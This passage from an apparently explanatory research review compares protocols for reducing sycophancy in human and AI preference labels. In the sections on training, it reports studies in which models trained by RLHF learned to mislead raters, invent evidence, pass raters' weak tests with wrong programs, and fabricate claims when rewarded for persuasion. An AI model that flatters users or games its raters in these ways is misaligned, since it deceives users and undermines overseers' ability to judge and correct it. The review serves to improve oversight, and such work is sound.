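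Community Alignment could support a better test, because Zhang and colleagues had the same people judge answers to both their own prompts and prompts the researchers had set, and collected written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not report separate margins for the two kinds of prompt. They also did not check whether raters who chose inappropriate agreement had called the answer accurate or kind, which would bear directly on whether those raters lacked knowledge or preferred agreement.

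### Changing what an AI judge values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only an AI judge's instructions, not its knowledge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value they prepared two rubrics, one that emphasised it and one that suppressed it in favour of its opposite. For supportiveness, one rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the other rewarded appropriate doubt and honest criticism.

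The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored Llama 3.2 3B's answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on the scores from each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, they tested each copy on 3,328 messages written to elicit agreement from an assistant.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

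On average, the emphasised rubrics produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than their partners. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The difference was still growing, up from 1.66 points at step 500.

The judge's knowledge was the same under both rubrics, so this is good evidence that instructions alone can change how much a judge rewards agreement. It doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause the problem, because the researchers picked values that would favour sycophancy, and some of the rubrics nearly required it. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to prefer answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

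Rubrics that asked for honest correction had only a small effect in the other direction. The model still agreed inappropriately on 37% of the test messages, one point below the neutral rubric. The judge saw the user's message, the answer and the rubric, but no information about whether the user's claim was true, so it may have favoured corrections but failed to recognise which answers needed them. The training was also short and the model small, so a longer run might have produced a bigger improvement.

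### How people rate advice that takes their side

The most direct evidence that people like agreement comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three of them, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that sided either with that person or with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to endorse or to condemn what the participant had done.

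In all three experiments, people rated advice as higher in quality when it took their side. The differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points out of 7 in the imagined disputes and 0.46 in the real ones, or roughly 9% to 15%. In the live chats, people also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

These ratings seem to support the preference explanation, but participants may not have recognised the agreement as flattery. They often described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever chatbot they had used. If they thought the advice was impartial, they may have rated it highly because they believed it was right. But they may have believed this because they wanted to be right themselves, in which case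 the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle.

The advice also changed what people believed. After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, by about one point on a 7-point scale. A rating given after reading an answer therefore partly reflects a belief that the answer created.

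Two features of the study's design probably exaggerate participants' preference for agreement. First, it had no neutral condition, and the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated it lower for its harshness rather than its disagreement. Second, the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and had no independent verdict, so the agreeing chatbot may sometimes have been correct.

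Each participant saw only one kind of advice, and nobody compared two answers to someone else's prompt. The results are therefore most relevant to thumbs-up ratings and author-coupled labels.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study seems to have varied both what raters know and whether they can see the user's opinion. An experiment that did both could run as follows:

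1. A few days beforehand, ask raters many factual questions, including whether muscle turns into fat, and record their answers and confidence.
2. Prepare mixed pairs on those questions, and choose at random whether the user states the true or the false view.
3. Give each rater some pairs with a correct reference and some without, and show the user's opinion on half of each.
4. Collect the preference label, then ask which answer is more accurate.

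The invented figures below show label accuracy when the user is wrong. Ordinary labels are 60% accurate in every row, so we cannot tell from those labels alone which explanation is correct.

| Why raters choose the false answer | Opinion shown, no reference | Opinion shown, with reference | Opinion hidden, no reference | Opinion hidden, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share the false belief | 60% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
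| They are unsure and trust the user | 60% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| They know the truth but side with the user | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Some share the belief and others side with the user | 60% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| They know the truth but prefer a warmer tone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If raters share the user's false belief, the developer should pay for references and skip blinding. If they are unsure and trust the user, references are still enough, although blinding helps a little. If they side with the user, references are a waste of money and blinding solves the problem. If both causes are present, each remedy closes only part of the gap, so the developer needs both. If neither remedy helps, raters probably have a different idea of what makes an answer good, and the developer should change the guideline.

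The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that give raters a reference. Raters in both can see the correct answer, so if accuracy still falls when the opinion is visible, lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause.

Raters can also read a reference and not believe it, which their recorded beliefs can help detect. If the remaining errors come mostly from raters who began with the misconception, they may be rejecting the reference. If errors are just as common among raters who knew the answer all along, it is more likely that raters are siding with the user. The follow-up question is another check, because a rater who calls the correction more accurate but prefers the other answer values something besides accuracy. The question has to come after the label, or it would remind raters to put accuracy first.

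A reference could have the same side effect, since raters can infer from it that accuracy matters. Raters in the other conditions should therefore see a note of similar length with a true but unhelpful fact, and all raters should get the same guideline. The user is right in about half of the pairs, so the results will also show whether any raters have started to favour responses that contradict the user.

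Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 independent labels in each condition, or roughly 5,500 in all when the user is right half the time. Raters should be fairly evenly divided on the questions, as they were in the debate experiment in which people with false beliefs improved most. Otherwise, too few will hold the misconception to analyse separately.

The design needs questions with known answers, so it can't explain Chatbot Arena's large margin on invalid moral claims. It also uses independent raters, while Shapira and colleagues expect more bias in author-coupled labels, where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. In that case, researchers can vary only the reference. They could find people who hold a misconception, have them ask about it in their own words, and show half of them a reference before they choose between answers. If these people accept that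 the reference is right but still choose the answer that agrees with their original belief, the developer will need someone else to judge the answers.

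## How far each protocol moves labels toward accuracy

A protocol can make labels more accurate without making raters less biased. Suppose raters choose correctly 80% of the time when the truth matches their belief and 50% of the time when it doesn't, and a developer can afford only one of two protocols.

| | Accuracy, truth matches belief | Accuracy, truth contradicts belief | Average | Agreement gap |
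|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| Protocol A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Protocol B | 75% | 70% | 72.5% | 5 points |

Protocol A raises average accuracy by 10 points but leaves the gap unchanged, while Protocol B raises average accuracy by 7.5 points and nearly closes the gap. These averages assume that raters' beliefs are right on half the items, but A has the higher average whenever their beliefs are right on more than 40%.

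Protocol B is still the better choice for correcting misconceptions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on A's labels scores the correct answer 2.20 higher when raters already believed it, but only 0.41 higher when they didn't. With B's labels, the differences are 1.10 and 0.85. When raters are mistaken, the correct answer's reward advantage is therefore about twice as large under B as under A.

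### The protocols side by side

The table gives the most relevant result for each protocol. "No direct test" means that no published study seems to have measured how the protocol changes label accuracy, so the row describes the nearest evidence.

| Protocol | What researchers measured | Raters | Without → with the protocol | Agreement gap measured? | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Kappa with human verdicts, on questions the rater had got wrong | GPT-4o (Krumdick and colleagues) | 0.30 → 0.83 | Roughly (0.48 → 0.09 in kappa) | About an hour of expert time per question |
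| Source paragraphs | Accuracy on single claims | Crowdworkers, 16 per group (Si and colleagues) | 59% → 73% | No | 2.5 minutes per claim |
| Simulated outcomes | Rating of a misleading assistant, out of 5 | About 100 people (Liang and colleagues) | 3.74 → 2.65 | No | No figure |
| AI-written critiques | Planted flaws found | OpenAI's labellers (Saunders and colleagues) | 27% → 45% | No | About 6 minutes per summary, with or without critiques |
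| Debate | Accuracy on disputed claims | 51 people (Rahman and colleagues) | 63% → 70% | No | About 11 minutes per session |
| Debate | Accuracy on unfamiliar science | 92 people (Carro and colleagues) | 41% → 58% | Yes (42 → 26 points) | No figure |
| Hiding the user's opinion | No direct test. Nearest: siding with the user in disputes | GPT-4.1 (Christian and Mazor) | Large bias → much smaller | No | Rewriting and checking each prompt |
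| Separating rater and author | No direct test | None | None | No | Little extra |
| Opinion-swapped pairs | No direct test. Nearest: following a stated opinion | Claude Opus 4.6 (Bhalla and Gligorić) | Score of 1.40 → 0.02 | No | At least two labels per pair |
| Guidelines | No direct test. Nearest: judging studies of the death penalty evenly | People with strong views (Lord and colleagues) | Bias → no clear bias | No | Almost nothing per label |
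| Screening by calibration | No direct test. Nearest: weighting votes by political leaning | 110 crowdworkers (Gemalmaz and Yin) | Usually beat a majority vote | No | About 5% extra to repeat some items |

The protocols that inform raters have the best evidence, but most of it is about accuracy. Only two rows in the table include an agreement gap, and one of those comes from an AI rater. The protocols that aim to reduce raters' reward for siding with the user have not been tested directly, although they are among the cheapest.

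McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques of code agreed with each other more when they could see a description of a known bug, which works like a reference answer. This evidence comes from human raters, but it only partly fills the gaps because it concerns agreement rather than accuracy.

For protocols that hide opinions from raters, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared AI models that judged two conflicting answers neutrally with models that received one of the answers as a user's objection. Accuracy rose by a net 24.6% with neutral judging and 17.1% when the user objected confidently. Some of the difference may come from the models defending an answer they had already given, which a rater comparing other people's answers has no reason to do.

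### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons are within a single study, such as Krumdick and colleagues' tests with and without references, or Si and colleagues' comparison between paragraphs and AI explanations.

The protocols' improvements were measured on different outcomes, so their sizes shouldn't be used to rank the protocols. An 18-point rise in planted flaws found isn't usefully comparable to a 14-point rise in accuracy, because a rater can find another flaw in an answer and still prefer it. In Saunders and colleagues' test on pairs of answers, AI-written critiques made raters faster but not clearly more accurate.

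Even results in the same unit can be hard to compare. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in one study and 16 in the other, so the task and raters can matter as much as the protocol. Carro and colleagues' participants also started below 50%, which left them more room to improve. Protocols that provide a reference answer have an even bigger advantage, because they give the rater the solution.

The size of debate's gain also depends on the baseline. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 10 points but improved on the raters' own first answers by only 7. The researchers hand-picked the debate raters, so even this internal comparison is less reliable than one with random assignment.

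Labels can also differ in usefulness in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Rahman and colleagues' raters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After consultancy, raters would have scored better by always saying 50%, so a developer could not have relied on their confidence to decide which labels to check.

### What a label costs

Raters can reuse a reference, so an hour of expert time spent on one is spread across all the labels for that question. The hour adds 20 minutes per label if three raters each judge one pair, but only one minute if the developer collects 60 labels on answers to the same question.

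Debate doesn't offer this saving, because every rater has to read the arguments. Rahman and colleagues paid people about $16 an hour for their screening survey. At that rate, an 11-minute debate costs roughly $2.90 in rater time.

Critiques seem to add little or no time to labelling. In an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unaided labellers took 6.3 minutes per summary and made an average of 0.74 criticisms. With four critiques, they took 5.8 minutes and made 1.06 criticisms, and with eight, they took 6.3 minutes and made 1.31.

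A protocol should also improve accuracy more than simply spending the same money on more raters. Suppose an unaided judgement takes about two minutes, so that five cost about as much as one debate. Rahman and colleagues' raters were right 63.2% of the time before debate and 70% after it, but a majority vote of five raters with the same initial accuracy would be right about 74% of the time. Carro and colleagues' participants were right only 41.3% of the time before debate and 58% after it. In their case debate does better, because a majority vote of five such people would be right only about 34% of the time.

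The calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes and that all items are equally hard, so it overstates the accuracy of voting. It still suggests that debate is worthwhile mainly on questions that most raters get wrong.

### Whether the gains survive training

All these figures come from raters judging a fixed set of answers. Once a developer trains an assistant on the labels, its answers change and may become harder to judge.

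Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve competition problems.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they imitated how people check code by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

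The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned $3 for a correct reading judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

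| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | Accuracy of all judgements, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

After training, the model's share of correct answers hardly improved, but raters approved more of its answers. To measure wrong approvals fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters' overall accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points, which is about as large as the gains from debate.

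Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. The researchers had trained the raters and removed candidates who blindly agreed with the model, but this did not prevent the problem. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. One incorrect program passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

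When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

#### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the set-up produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained was given about the first tenth of a typical passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in roughly 86 to 88% of cases. Because the model usually couldn't find the correct answer and wasn't rewarded for correctness, training could teach it little except persuasion.

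Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but used full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on both the missing text and other details of the set-up.

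The criticism is strong, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had milder problems, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen, Zhong and colleagues argued that the limited information was realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either.

The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually causes this. No user in the experiment stated an opinion, so it provides little evidence about agreement bias.

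The dispute also reveals a problem for any protocol that informs raters. A rater may choose correctly because of a reference or a source, but the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer. If it can't distinguish true answers from false ones, it will learn to reward other features that the preferred answers share, such as a confident tone. Developers should check the reward model's accuracy as well as the raters', and give the model the same evidence where they can.

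#### Other evidence from training

Simulations support the general concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on satisfaction in a simulated marketplace increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked also became more common.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers rewarded small models for changing the beliefs of simulated listeners. On one set of test cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. A model trained on stubborn listeners used false information nearly all the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on neutral ones. Raters with firm beliefs might also encourage an assistant to invent evidence, though a reward for changing someone's mind is much cruder than a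 preference label.

A protocol's benefit sometimes lasts through training. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers did better with the assistant trained on simulated outcomes. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, an AI critic kept accuracy from falling as training continued.

### Why a protocol needs a second measurement

Raters can approve a larger share of a model's wrong answers after the model is trained, even if their judgement hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers contain an obvious error and 20% contain a subtle one. Ordinary raters approve 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones, so they approve 20% of wrong answers overall. Suppose training then keeps each wrong answer in proportion to how often raters approve it. Subtle errors now make up 60% of the remaining wrong answers, and the same raters approve 40% of wrong answers overall.

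The ranking of protocols can depend on whether errors are obvious or subtle. In the table below, protocol C helps raters catch every obvious error, while protocol D halves their approval of subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors approved | Subtle errors approved | All wrong answers approved, before training | All wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | 10% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
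| Protocol C | 0% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Protocol D | 10% | 30% | 14% | 19% |

Protocol D is the better choice for a developer who plans several rounds of labelling and training. Protocol C looks slightly better at first, but the errors that remain after training on its labels are all subtle, and raters still approve most of them.

Wrong approvals should have their own column because they directly reward false answers and can be the most common error. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, wrong approvals made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 combinations of model and format.

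### A common test

A fair comparison would run every protocol on the same items and then repeat the measurement after training:

1. Record raters' beliefs in advance, and choose questions and raters so that about half of the raters hold the false belief on each question.
2. Write mixed pairs on these questions, with the user right in half of them. The experts who settle the correct answers should not write the references, or the reference group would score well even when both were wrong.
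3. Randomly assign raters to the protocols and to an unaided group, with the same pay, and record how long each label takes.
4. Report accuracy separately for each combination of a right or wrong user and a right or wrong rater. Compare each protocol with a majority vote of unaided raters that costs the same.
5. Train copies of one starting model on each group's labels, using the same pairs and several training runs per group.
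6. Test each copy's sycophancy on new questions. Measure agreement with true beliefs too, in case a copy has learned to contradict everyone.
7. Recruit new raters to judge the trained copies' answers under each protocol.

A single training run can lead a developer to the wrong conclusion about a method because results can vary widely between runs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tested a method in which a model is told during training how strict its evaluator is. When a strict evaluator was specified, false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training. But the model learned to respond to the evaluator's strictness in only six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

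Finding raters with opposing beliefs is affordable. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people for $1,973 and kept 68, which comes to about $29 per rater kept.

Measuring the agreement gap takes many more labels than measuring accuracy. With the raters from the first example, about 300 independent labels per protocol would usually be enough to detect a 10-point rise in average accuracy. Detecting a fall in the gap from 30 points to 20 would take about 1,300. Collecting that many labels with debate would take roughly 240 hours of rater time, or $3,800 at $16 an hour.

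In the final step, raters using each protocol should judge answers from every trained copy, not just the one trained on their own group's labels. If only the raters using debate do worse on answers from the copy trained on debate labels, that copy has probably learned to exploit debate. If raters using every protocol do worse on those answers, the copy's errors have become harder to spot in general.
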